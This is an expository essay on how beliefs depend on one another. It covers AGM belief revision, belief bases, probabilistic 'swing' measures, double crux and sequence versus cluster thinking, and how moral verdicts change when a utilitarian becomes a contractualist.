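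Gärdenfors and several other writers say that the least entrenched beliefs go first. Rott quotes them in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* and concludes that this misdescribes their own theory. He proves that in a wide range of revisions, when two beliefs together imply something that has to go, the theory has the person give up the more entrenched one and keep the other.

Rott makes a similar objection to the idea that a person should change as little as possible. Suppose someone who believed not-p now has to accept p. For each old belief q that she keeps when she could have dropped it, she gains a new belief, "p and q". So if we compare only which beliefs have changed, no consistent outcome is closer to the original than another. Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation therefore can't guide her until someone has ranked the beliefs by importance, and logic alone does not supply the ranking.

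### Belief sets and belief bases

AGM's set K contains every logical consequence of Ruth's beliefs, so K doesn't show which of them are derived. Logicians count a conditional as true whenever its second half is true, so because Ruth believes F2, K also contains "if D3, then F2". F2 then follows from D3 and this conditional, just as D3 follows from F2 and A. K contains the premises and conclusions of both arguments, but no record that Ruth reasoned from F2 to D3 and never the other way.

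People often describe AGM as a coherence theory because it treats all beliefs equally and requires only that they fit together. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses usually associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs by a logically closed set. The paper attributes this to the lack of a distinction between derived and non-derived beliefs, and suggests that only the coherence of non-derived beliefs matters for justification.

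A belief base restores the distinction by listing only the beliefs that a person holds independently of the others. Everything else that follows from the list is derived, and the person loses it when the list no longer implies it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these two beliefs. Bob's contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. The two bases have the same consequences. When both men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't.

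Bases also avoid recovery, an awkward feature of AGM contraction. Recovery requires that a person who gives up a belief and later accepts it again also regain all the beliefs that were lost with it. Suppose somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later she hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for this was the novel. If her base lists the son and the daughter as separate beliefs, giving up the belief that Cleopatra had a child removes both, and accepting it again doesn't restore them.

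Ruth's base is her list of eight premises, and deleting F2 from it removes D3 and D4, as before. But a base can also contain a belief that other beliefs support. If Ruth had stood in the farmyard and simply felt certain that buying these birds was wrong, D3 would belong in her base, and deleting F2 would no longer remove it. Whoever draws up the base has to decide from facts about the person, rather than from logic, which beliefs have this independent standing.

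### Whether we need a record of reasons

Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors both argued against the approach behind Doyle's system. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, and in experiments they have often kept beliefs after losing the original evidence for them. Harman thought this was reasonable. His principle of conservatism allows a person to keep believing something until she has a particular reason to stop. Gärdenfors added that tracking where beliefs come from is "intellectually extremely costly". He argued that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most of their beliefs will remain justified without any records.

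Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches need. A program with no assumptions of the "unless" kind can update its beliefs in time proportional at worst to the cube of the number of beliefs in its reasons. If it has such assumptions, the time can grow exponentially. But revision by a fixed entrenchment ordering can also take exponential time, not counting the time needed to update the ordering. And if the ordering contained all the information in the reasons, as Gärdenfors hoped, keeping it up to date would probably take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

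This is a good answer for computers, but it hardly applies to people, who forget things that a machine could easily store. Doyle accepts that his system matches human behaviour poorly, but replies that a theory of belief revision need not be psychologically accurate, and that most work on the subject in artificial intelligence has aimed to build useful reasoning programs. Someone mapping a dozen beliefs hardly needs to worry about the work of keeping records. Forgetting is a bigger problem, because Ruth may sincerely give reasons that she put together after forming her beliefs, and the map would then show dependencies that never existed.

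In reply to Harman, Doyle shows that a record of reasons can include conservatism. Each belief gets an extra reason: nobody has directly challenged it. If we add this to Ruth's map and delete F2, she keeps D3 and D4, because nobody has challenged them. That may well be how she would behave. So when the deletion test gives F2 a load of two, it means that two beliefs lose the support they had from other beliefs, not that Ruth will stop holding them.

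Gärdenfors also thought that a separate record of reasons was unnecessary, because an entrenchment ordering already contains the information. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, then under the ordering she will give up her belief about the hat when she gives up her belief about the rain. If he wears it in all weathers, she will keep the belief about the hat. Following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, Gärdenfors considered a general definition on which p is a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q too. Doyle points out that this definition fails when a belief has more than one reason. On Ruth's map, neither E1 nor O1 would count as a reason for D1, since D1 survives the loss of either one. The same objection applies to using the deletion test to find reasons. A belief with a load of zero may still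 support several others, even though nothing on the map depends on it.

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further than Doyle and argue that revision makes no sense without the arguments. AGM represents new information as a bare sentence, p, and describes how K changes when a person adds it. Pollock and Gillies reply that the change depends on how she came to believe p. Suppose Ruth learns that industrial farms do not breed drug-resistant infections. If she learns it from a large new study, she can keep everything else on her map. If she learns it because the journalist who told her about the infections admits he knew the story was false, she should also doubt whatever else she learned from him, perhaps including how the farms keep their hens.

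Their second objection concerns new information that contradicts nothing a person already believes. In AGM, she adds such information to her set of beliefs, K, and gives up nothing. But suppose she believes that an object is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object could still be red, so there is no contradiction, but she has lost her reason for thinking it is. Pollock and Gillies call such information an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the connection between a reason and a conclusion. A defender of AGM could reply that she must already have believed the lighting was normal, so the new information did contradict K. That seems plausible here, but it requires K to contain a belief that nothing is wrong with any of her sources, and someone would still have to record which conclusions depend on each part of that belief.

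Pollock and Gillies's own definition of contraction is less convincing. They propose that removing p means removing every argument for p. Read literally, this means that when Ruth gave up D3, she would lose every belief in the arguments that led to it, including six of her eight premises, even though she could have removed D3 by giving up F2 alone. Ruth can see her options by recording the arguments, but she still needs some ordering of her beliefs to choose between them.

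### Load without justification

So far, a belief's load has depended on which other beliefs it is a reason for. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt developed a broader idea, generative entrenchment, which is the degree to which other things in a developing system depend on a given part of it. If a gene acts early in an embryo's development, most of what happens later may depend on it, so changing it is likely to be disastrous and evolution tends to preserve it. Wimsatt has also applied the idea to culture and technology. Despite its name, generative entrenchment is a kind of load, and Wimsatt uses it to predict resistance to change, which is what "entrenchment" ordinarily means.

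Applied to beliefs, this measure counts everything that would change if a belief were given up, whether or not the belief was a reason for it. For example, Ruth's belief in moral facts, M, might keep her interested in moral questions. If she gave it up, she might stop reading about farming and never form the views about fish or pigs she otherwise would have, even though M would not have been her reason for any of them. The deletion test misses this kind of dependence because it follows only the reasons on the map. To find it, someone would have to observe what else changes when people change their minds about M.

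Things with many dependents tend to change rarely, but there are exceptions, even in biology. Some echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins, have lost the larval stage that their relatives go through, apparently with little harm. Beliefs can be exceptions too, such as Hasan's belief that today is Sunday, which has many dependents but is easily corrected.

### Weakening a belief instead of deleting it

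The deletion test treats support as all or nothing, so it gives E1 a load of zero even though Ruth would presumably be less sure that hens suffer if she lost faith in the research. Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, describe a model that can register such a change. Each belief has a starting credibility and a level of confidence, both between 0 and 1. Where there are no contradictions, the confidence x of a belief is

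x = (1 − α)b + α(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where b is its starting credibility, x₁, x₂ and so on are the confidence levels of the beliefs that support it, and each w is the strength of that support. The number α determines how much the support counts compared with the starting credibility. To represent trouble with a belief, Nikooroo and Engel reduce the support that it gives to others and calculate every confidence level again. They designed this for handling contradictions, but it also works as a graded deletion test, with the total fall in confidence elsewhere as the measure of load.

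Suppose that α is 0.5 and that E1 and O1 both have a fixed confidence of 0.8. Each supports D1 with a strength of 0.5, D1 supports D2 with a strength of 1, and D1 and D2 both have a starting credibility of 0.5. We leave out C to keep the sums short. The confidence of D1 is then 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.65, and that of D2 is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.575. If we halve the support from E1, D1 falls to 0.55 and D2 to 0.525. These drops add up to 0.15, which is E1's load on this measure, and two-thirds of it comes from D1, the belief E1 supports directly.

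The strengths in this example are invented, and anyone who used the model on a real person would have to estimate them. A more serious problem is that the formula adds up all the support for a belief, so it does not distinguish premises that support it only together from premises that would each be enough alone. If Ruth lost F2, both of her arguments for D3 would fail, but in this model F1, D2 and A would still support D3 as strongly as before.

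## Estimating how far a conclusion depends on one belief

We need to put a number on a person's confidence to say how much less likely a conclusion becomes when she gives up one belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this number a credence. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it.

To find out how far Ines's opposition to the congestion charge depends on her belief about traffic, we can ask her two questions. How confident would she be that the council should drop the charge if she learned that it would not reduce traffic? And how confident would she be if she learned that it would? Suppose she answers 0.9 and 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is the swing of her belief about traffic on her conclusion. In general, for a belief B and a conclusion C,

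swing = P(C given B) − P(C given not-B).

Paul, who objects to rationing streets by ability to pay, answers 0.85 and 0.8, so his swing is only 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* lists this difference as one measure of how much a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis.

Ines's answers also constrain her overall confidence, which has to be a mixture of the two:

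P(C) = P(B) × P(C given B) + P(not-B) × P(C given not-B).

If she is 0.8 confident that the charge won't reduce traffic, her confidence that the council should drop it is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76. If she had said 0.95, at least one of her answers would be wrong, because a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2 can't be higher than 0.9.

Then the trial takes place and traffic falls by a quarter. Ines still isn't certain that the charge works, since those six months may have been unusual, but her confidence in B drops from 0.8 to 0.1. Jeffrey's rule covers this kind of partial change. It uses the same formula with the new confidence in B and the same two conditional answers, so her confidence in C is now 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. She can find the size of the drop more quickly by multiplying the swing by the change in B, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The same news would lower Paul's confidence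 in C by only 0.035.

The rule works only if the news leaves the conditional answers unchanged. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey said that the ordinary method of updating on a proposition requires that the person now fully believes it and that its relevance to everything else has not changed. His own rule keeps only the second condition. Suppose the trial report also shows that traffic fell mainly because cleaners and carers gave up jobs in the centre. Ines might then be 0.6 confident that the council should drop the charge even if it does reduce traffic. Her overall confidence that the council should drop it would be 0.63, although her belief about traffic has changed just as much as before.

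A swing also can't show which of two beliefs rests on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that if B makes C more probable, then C makes B more probable. So Ruth's conclusion that buying the chicken is wrong has a swing on her premises, just as they have swings on it. Adding up a belief's swings on other beliefs would give a graded measure of its load, but only if we already knew which of those beliefs it supports.

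### Chains, shared premises and many small reasons

The way a conclusion's supports are arranged largely determines how much it depends on any one belief. The simplest arrangement is a chain. Suppose an argument needs four premises, each with a probability of 0.9, and nothing else supports the conclusion. If the premises are independent, so that learning that some are true doesn't change the probability of the rest, the probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. For simplicity, we count the conclusion as false whenever a premise is false, though a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails.

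Refuting any one premise then lowers the conclusion's probability from 0.66 to 0. Each premise has a swing of 0.73, the probability that the other three are all true. The conclusion depends most on the weakest premise. If one of the four had a probability of only 0.5, its swing would still be 0.73, but the swing of each of the others would fall to about 0.41.

The second arrangement resembles Ruth's case against buying the chicken, in which two arguments share F2, the rule against causing serious harm for a small benefit. Suppose F2 has a probability of 0.9, and the rest of each argument has a probability of 0.6, independently of F2 and of the other argument. If F2 is true, the probability that at least one argument succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Multiplying by 0.9 gives an overall probability of 0.756. Refuting the claim about infections would lower this to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while refuting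 F2 would lower it to 0 because both arguments depend on it.

In the third arrangement, many small considerations each make the conclusion somewhat more likely. This case is easier to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has ten considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. We can multiply the ratios together if the considerations are independent of one another both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. The odds then rise to about 57.7 to 1, a probability of 0.983. Without one of the ten, the probability is 0.975. If that consideration turned out to favour the other side just as strongly,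 the probability would still be 0.96. The person would have to lose five of the ten before her confidence fell below 0.9.

| Structure | Confidence at the start | What goes wrong | Confidence afterwards | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four premises in a chain, each 0.9 | 0.66 | Any one premise is false | 0 | 0.73 |
| Two routes at 0.6 sharing a premise at 0.9 | 0.756 | One route fails | 0.54 | 0.36 |
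| The same | 0.756 | The shared premise is false | 0 | 0.84 |
| Ten considerations, each multiplying the odds by 1.5 | 0.983 | One consideration favours the other side | 0.96 | 0.02 |

All these figures assume independence. Adams and Levine regard such assumptions as inductive, meaning that logic alone doesn't justify them, and ask what follows without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the basic result. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For the chain, that sum is 0.4, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.6 however the premises are related. The figure of 0.66 is close to this minimum. If the premises are always true or false together, the probability is 0.9.

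Adams refined this result by giving each premise a weight, its degree of essentialness. To find the weight, look for the smallest group of premises that includes this one, whose removal would break the argument, and in which every member is needed to break it. The weight is 1 divided by the size of that group. If we treat the links on Ruth's map as logical implications, the weights for D3, her belief that buying the chicken is wrong, are:

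- F2 gets 1, because removing it is enough.
- A (the infections), F1 (suffering is bad whoever suffers it) and C (how industrial farms keep hens) get 1/2, because removing A together with either of the others is enough.
- E1 and O1 (the research and the farm visit) get 1/3, because D3 survives unless both of them go and A goes too.
- S and M get 0, because D3 doesn't depend on them.

The uncertainty of D3 is then at most the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties. Deleting premises one at a time gave F1, A, E1 and O1 a load of zero, the same as M. But their weights differ from M's, and the weights of F1 and A differ from those of E1 and O1.

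### Cruxes and double crux

People can usually resolve a disagreement by finding which beliefs somebody would have to give up to change her mind, without needing a full set of probabilities. EA Forum's *Crux* defines a person's crux for a view as any belief that, if she stopped holding it, would lead her to drop the view. Ines's belief about traffic is a crux for her, because without it her confidence that the council should drop the charge falls to 0.2.

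Dependence is a matter of degree, but this definition divides beliefs into two classes, sometimes in odd places. For someone who believes whatever she thinks more likely than not, a belief counts as a crux if losing it would lower her confidence in the conclusion from 0.52 to 0.48, but not if losing it would cause the much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.6.

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for two people who disagree. It asks them to look for a double crux, a belief that they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind about the original question. The steps are:

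1. Find a disagreement. It can be one of degree, as when one person is 60 per cent sure of something and the other is 90 per cent sure.
2. Make it specific. Define the terms, choose a test case, and where possible ask what somebody should do.
3. List separately the beliefs that would change your own mind, then compare lists and look for a belief that is a crux for both of you.
4. Imagine that belief settled each way, and check whether you would really change your mind.
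5. If you can't yet test the belief, treat it as the new disagreement and repeat the steps until you reach something you can look up or try out. Then test it.

In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and the other disagrees. The first thinks uniforms soften class distinctions, because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The second thinks this is wildly optimistic. If the first would stop supporting uniforms after learning that they don't have this effect, and the second would accept them after learning that they do, they have found a double crux. They can then stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence about how students in uniform treat one another.

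In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook, Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody has checked the facts. They have at least agreed on what evidence would matter. But the agreement is demanding. If both are certain that uniforms are right when they soften class distinctions and wrong when they don't, the swing is 1, so neither can give any weight to cost, comfort or freedom of expression unless those questions are already settled.

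The chain shows when a double crux is likely to exist. If someone accepts a conclusion because of four premises, each premise is a crux for her. If someone else rejects the conclusion but accepts three of the premises, only the fourth is a crux for him, so it is a double crux. If he rejects two of the premises, persuading him of one won't change his mind. CFAR also allows for less tidy cases. A person might have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support her view, so she could give up three and still keep it. CFAR advises people in this position to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

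A true rejection, an idea from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a person's crux for rejecting something. According to the EA Forum, people often raise objections that are not their true rejection, and would still say no if someone fully answered them. The study that Paul likes to quote against congestion charges is an objection of this kind. Before rebutting it, a councillor could ask him, "If the study turned out to be wrong, would you support the charge?"

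### Whether considered opinions have cruxes

Lewis (2017), in the LessWrong post *Contra double crux*, argues that cruxes are rare where reasonable people disagree about difficult questions, and double cruxes much rarer, because considered opinions usually rest on a balance of many considerations. Lewis expects that he would remain fairly sceptical about God even if somebody persuaded him that the existence of evil is not good evidence against God. He also wouldn't be surprised if a believer who came to accept the argument from evil kept her faith on other grounds. As with the ten considerations, no single belief would settle the disagreement for either of them.

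A crux can also matter more to one person in a disagreement than to the other. Lewis and a friend bet on whether a research institute was doing good work. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but thought his friend might lose and still view the institute favourably for other reasons.

In the discussion that followed, Lewis proposed a test. If giving up B would make someone give up C, then she thinks C can't be true unless B is, so she shouldn't be more confident in C than in B. Suppose someone says that her crux for opposing a tax rise is that it would cause a recession. If she is 90 per cent sure that the rise is a bad idea but only 60 per cent sure that it would cause a recession, she has contradicted herself, because she should think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the rise is not a bad idea. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes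 named by people trained in the technique would break this rule. He thought that in those cases the person had mistaken a strong consideration for a crux.

An instructor who had been developing the technique for the Center replied that many reasons can depend on one background assumption. He had many reasons to think that objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and experiments at school. If he found out that he was on the Moon, they would all become irrelevant at once, though none would be false. Similarly, two people may accept the same evidence but disagree about whether it applies. Suppose the ten considerations bear on the conclusion only if some assumption holds, and the person is 99 per cent sure of it. Her confidence in the conclusion is about 0.98. If she gives up the assumption, her confidence returns to 0.5. The assumption has a swing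 of almost 0.5, but she may never list it as a reason because she takes it for granted.

The instructor also said that he found single cruxes more often than one might expect, especially when people with similar goals disagreed about what to do. In one conversation about open borders, two people discovered that one of them thought opening borders would hardly change the number of immigrants. They settled the matter with published statistics and a rough estimate. It seems fair to limit the method to such disputes, because people who share most of their aims have fewer premises left to disagree about, whereas a dispute about God may involve dozens.

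Another reply was that the method still helps when there is no strict crux. Someone with twelve reasons for ordering pizza can look for the one that would shift the odds most. Lewis agreed that this was sensible but denied that it was double crux. He had seen very good philosophers do something similar. Each person names the strongest considerations, they rank these by how much each would move them and how open each is to change, and they move on when a topic stops producing results. By that point the two sides disagreed more about whether the word "crux" helped than about how to hold a conversation.

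A third reply was that most people don't weigh their reasons as carefully as Lewis supposed, but change their minds suddenly on one point and collect the other reasons afterwards. Lewis answered that anyone who finds a crux should therefore worry that she may have given one consideration too much weight, and should check whether people who know the subject agree that so much depends on it. His advice is good for long-contested questions, but less suited to Ines, whose question may really depend on what happens to traffic.

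The evidence that double crux works is thin. A member of the Center's staff reported figures from 124 workshop participants, who had about twenty minutes in pairs to try it. The 49 per cent who said they had found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, against 7.56 for those who had not. The difference is small, and finding a crux may not have caused it, since pairs who were getting on well may have found cruxes more easily. Lewis added that people who pay for a workshop have reasons to think well of it, as do those who teach it. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* noted that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to the Center. None of this counts much against asking people for their cruxes, but it gives no reason to assume that they will have any.

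### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Some of the disagreement about cruxes may arise because people reach conclusions differently. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two styles in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, she considers what several perspectives recommend and weighs each recommendation by how robust she thinks the perspective is, meaning how likely it is to survive further investigation.

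He compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that funds research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then adjusts the estimates down. She halves the vaccination estimate twice. She cuts the space estimate by 95 per cent because it is speculative, then by 75, 80 and 95 per cent for other reasons, leaving one eight-thousandth of it. The space charity still comes out ahead if her original estimate for it was more than 2,000 times the estimate for vaccination, and a guess about the value of all future people in space can easily make it that large. Her conclusion has an enormous swing on that guess. A cluster thinker can make the same calculation and count it in favour of the space charity, but she limits how much any uncertain calculation can affect her decision. She may choose vaccination because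 expert opinion and the records of similar charities favour it.

Sequence thinking therefore resembles the chain and shares its dangers. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who gave ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson thought each was 50 to 80 per cent likely. If they are independent, the probability of all ten is between about 0.001 and 0.11, so small differences in the guesses greatly change the result. Leaving out a single condition with a probability of one in 100,000 would make the estimate worthless.

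Cluster thinking resembles the ten considerations, but not exactly. Under the odds rule, a consideration with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 outweighs everything else on the list. A cluster thinker would let it do so only if she was also confident in the reasoning behind the number. This protects her from one bad guess, but, as Karnofsky admits, it could also lead her to give equal weight to the fact that one charity seems better run and to an argument that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. That would be a terrible mistake if the argument is right.

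Karnofsky thinks that cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, and that sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas and for discussion because it makes assumptions explicit. That helps explain why double crux appeals to people who like explicit arguments. But GiveWell's post also describes intelligent cluster thinkers who give a single unconvincing reason when asked why they believe something. Karnofsky suspects that they are weighing many considerations they can't easily list, and name one of the heavier ones. If someone using double crux treats that reason as a crux and refutes it, the person who gave it may look stubborn for not changing her mind, though she could be entirely consistent.

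### How the estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is probably counting one source several times. Suppose Ruth reads about drug-resistant infections in ten newspapers and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each article. If all ten repeated the same press release, they provide little more evidence than one article would, so a probability of 0.5 should rise to about 0.6, not 0.983. If five are independent and the other five share a source, it should rise to about 0.92. Premises can also be counted twice. Someone who calculated 0.54 for each of Ruth's two arguments and combined them as if they were independent would get 0.79 instead of 0.756, because she would be treating F2 as if it could be true in one argument and false in the other. If F2 has a probability of 0.5, the error grows, giving 0.51 instead of 0.42. Before multiplying, it helps to trace each consideration back a step or two and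 check whether any share a source or premise.

People also name cruxes that would not actually change their minds. Sabien mentions that two people may settle their supposed crux and find that one of them hasn't changed their view of the original question. Some people hide the belief that matters, for instance by burying it in a list of eleven supporting points so that an opponent wastes time on the other ten. Others sincerely misjudge themselves, since it is much easier to imagine that a belief is false than to predict what one would then think. Lewis's test catches some of these cases without settling any facts, because a person who is surer of the conclusion than of its supposed crux must have other support for the conclusion. Some experimenters have checked more directly, by arguing against people's stated reasons and measuring whether their conclusions changed.

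Finally, a large swing is not much use if nobody could be persuaded to doubt the belief. A British voter who wants a higher top rate of income tax would presumably stop wanting it if she came to believe that Britain didn't exist. The swing is as large as possible, but no conversation will change her confidence that Britain exists. The change in a conclusion is the swing multiplied by the change in the belief, so a swing of 0.3 on a belief that new evidence could lower by 0.5 could change the conclusion by 0.15, while a swing of 0.9 on a belief that nobody can shift would not change it at all.

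The same is true of some beliefs that people do dispute. A utilitarian and someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever their results may both know that this difference explains their disagreement about euthanasia. Lewis observes that good philosophers in this position often discuss something else, because neither expects to convert the other in one conversation. They might ask whether legal safeguards protect vulnerable patients. That question has a smaller swing for both of them, but they could learn something about it. If they then disagree about what would count as evidence that the safeguards work, testing the belief won't help until they settle that dispute about standards of evidence.

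## Basic moral commitments and the verdicts drawn from them

Ruth's map stops at two general moral beliefs: that suffering is bad whoever suffers it, and that we should not cause serious harm for a small benefit. Philosophers have proposed theories, such as utilitarianism, of why such considerations matter, and people who call a moral view foundational often mean a theory of this kind. If a person's verdicts follow from her theory, a new theory should bring new verdicts. We can test this by changing the theory and working the verdicts out again.

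### Factors and foundations

Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, separates two things that moral philosophers do. One is to list the normative factors, which are the features of an act that make it right or wrong. Suppose a man is standing on the shore while someone drowns, and he can reach her only by boat. Rowing out would save a life, which counts in favour of it. If the boat belongs to somebody else, taking it violates the owner's rights, which counts against it. If the woman is his wife, he may have a special obligation to her. What he should do depends on how these factors weigh against one another. Kagan sorts the plausible factors into four groups:

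- the goodness of the results
- general constraints, such as the prohibition on harming people
- special obligations, such as those that come from promises or from being a parent
- options, which let people pursue their own projects when doing the most good would cost them a great deal

The other activity is explaining why these factors count. Kagan calls such an explanation a foundational theory. Rule consequentialists hold that the right factors are those in the set of rules that would have the best results. Contractarians favour the rules that rational bargainers would choose, and ideal observer theorists favour those that a fully informed and impartially benevolent observer would endorse.

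The same basic moral idea can lead to different views about which factors matter in their own right. Act and rule consequentialists agree that morality is ultimately about promoting the good. Act consequentialists apply this idea to each act, so for them only the goodness of the results matters in its own right. Rule consequentialists apply it to rules, and since the best rules probably include keeping promises and not killing, these count in their own right too. The two can disagree about whether to break a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. Kagan finds the same choice between acts and rules in egoism, the view that morality ultimately serves the agent's own interests. An egoist who judges each act separately will cheat whenever it benefits her, but one who asks which rules would serve her interests may end up with a fairly ordinary morality.

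Different theories can also lead to the same factor. Rule consequentialists, contractarians and ideal observer theorists could all derive a prohibition on harming people. Some philosophers combine these theories in layers, so that egoism supports a contract and the contract supports rule consequentialism. If we know only that a person objects to harming people, we can't tell which of these theories, if any, she accepts.

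Kagan treats the plausibility of a foundational theory as a reason to accept the factors it generates, and the plausibility of those factors as a reason to accept the theory. He does not claim that foundational theories are more certain than the factors or that they need no support. A person may have become a rule consequentialist because the theory fitted what she already thought about promises and killing. The theory is then a derived belief for her, as Cohen's ultimate principles can be.

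Hurka, in *On Normative Ethics*, doubts that such theories often succeed. Some followers of Aristotle say we should promote other people's happiness because doing so expresses benevolence, a virtue we need in order to live well ourselves. Hurka thinks this is the wrong reason, and that we should do it because it makes the other person's life better. He prefers principles that stay closer to everyday judgements. For example, the principle that we owe more to people who stand in certain relations to us connects our duties to our children with our duties to our friends, without trying to justify either in other terms. If he is right, refuting someone's theory of why she has duties to her children will probably leave those duties as they were.

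### Ten verdicts under two theories

Suppose Leah is an act utilitarian. She thinks each act should produce as much well-being as possible, counting everyone's equally, and she holds ten verdicts because they follow from this view and the facts. She then gives up utilitarianism for the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare that person's objection to it with the objections other people would have to the alternatives.

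This differs from utilitarianism in two ways that affect its verdicts. First, people can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one large one. Second, a complaint can be about something other than well-being. A person can object that a rule that hands out benefits by race is disrespectful, even if a lottery would have left her no better off.

In the table, "unchanged" means contractualism also supports the verdict, and "changed" means it supports the opposite verdict. "Depends on facts" means contractualism supports the verdict only if certain facts hold that the verdict does not mention.

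| Leah's verdict as a utilitarian | After the change |
|---|---|
| Torturing someone for no reason is wrong | Unchanged |
| A city may allow driving, although some pedestrians will die | Unchanged |
| A lifeguard should save five swimmers rather than one | Unchanged |
| It is wrong to build a power plant that will poison people in 200 years | Unchanged |
| A convenient lie that harms nobody is permissible | Depends on facts |
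| A well-off person should give most of her income to distant strangers | Depends on facts |
| Eating chicken from industrial farms is wrong | Depends on facts |
| A surgeon should secretly kill one healthy person to save five patients | Changed |
| One man should suffer electric shocks so that millions can watch a match | Changed |
| A woman should delay pregnancy to have a healthier child | Changed |

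Leah still thinks torture is wrong, but for a new reason. As a utilitarian, she objected to the suffering. Now she objects that nobody could justify the torture to the victim. Contractualists think this explains why being tortured is worse than suffering the same injuries from lightning.

Driving is harder for a contractualist to justify. Suppose a careful driver kills Bob, a pedestrian. If Bob could object with hindsight, his death would outweigh the inconvenience that a ban on driving would cause any other single person, and by the same reasoning almost every risky activity would be wrong. Most contractualists, now including Scanlon, therefore think that people should judge a principle at least partly in advance. Beforehand, Bob faces a tiny risk and can expect large benefits, so he can't reasonably reject a principle that allows driving.

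The lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, and five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Under contractualism, each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, and none can complain on behalf of the others. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects that contractualism may therefore require giving everyone an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin, which would save fewer lives on average. Many contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of only one of the five, so tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they were not there, and each of them could object to that. The table assumes that this reply works, and anyone who rejects it should mark the verdict as changed.

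People in the distant future can't bargain with us, but someone poisoned by the power plant would clearly have a reasonable objection to our building it.

Whether a harmless lie is permissible now depends on what the listener relies on. If Leah tells a colleague that she has checked some figures when she hasn't, he could probably reject a principle that lets people mislead him whenever they expect no harm. If she tells her host that the soup was delicious, the host has much less to object to, since they both know that guests say this.

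As a utilitarian, Leah thought she should keep giving until she put her basic needs or her ability to earn at risk. Scanlon's principle is that we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. How much this requires depends on how often such a sacrifice would save somebody. If charities can always save another life cheaply, the sacrifices could add up to a lot. Contractualists also disagree about the principle itself. Elizabeth Ashford argues that contractualist reasoning requires great sacrifices, including giving up most of one's income.

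Leah used to object to industrial chicken farming because the hens suffer. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe one another, but he suggests two ways to account for obligations to animals. These obligations could belong to another part of morality, or trustees could object to principles on the animals' behalf. If Leah accepts neither, the hens' suffering no longer supports her verdict. The drug-resistant infections on Ruth's map might still support it, because they harm people, but only if the farms cause them.

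The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a surgeon whose five patients need different organs. A healthy person has the right blood type. If nobody would ever find out, killing him for his organs produces the most well-being. But anyone who might need a doctor could reject a principle that allows doctors to do this.

In the broadcast case, if enjoyment can be added across people, then with enough viewers the total outweighs the man's pain. Under contractualism it can't be added this way, so each viewer's complaint is compared with the man's separately, and none is nearly as serious as his.

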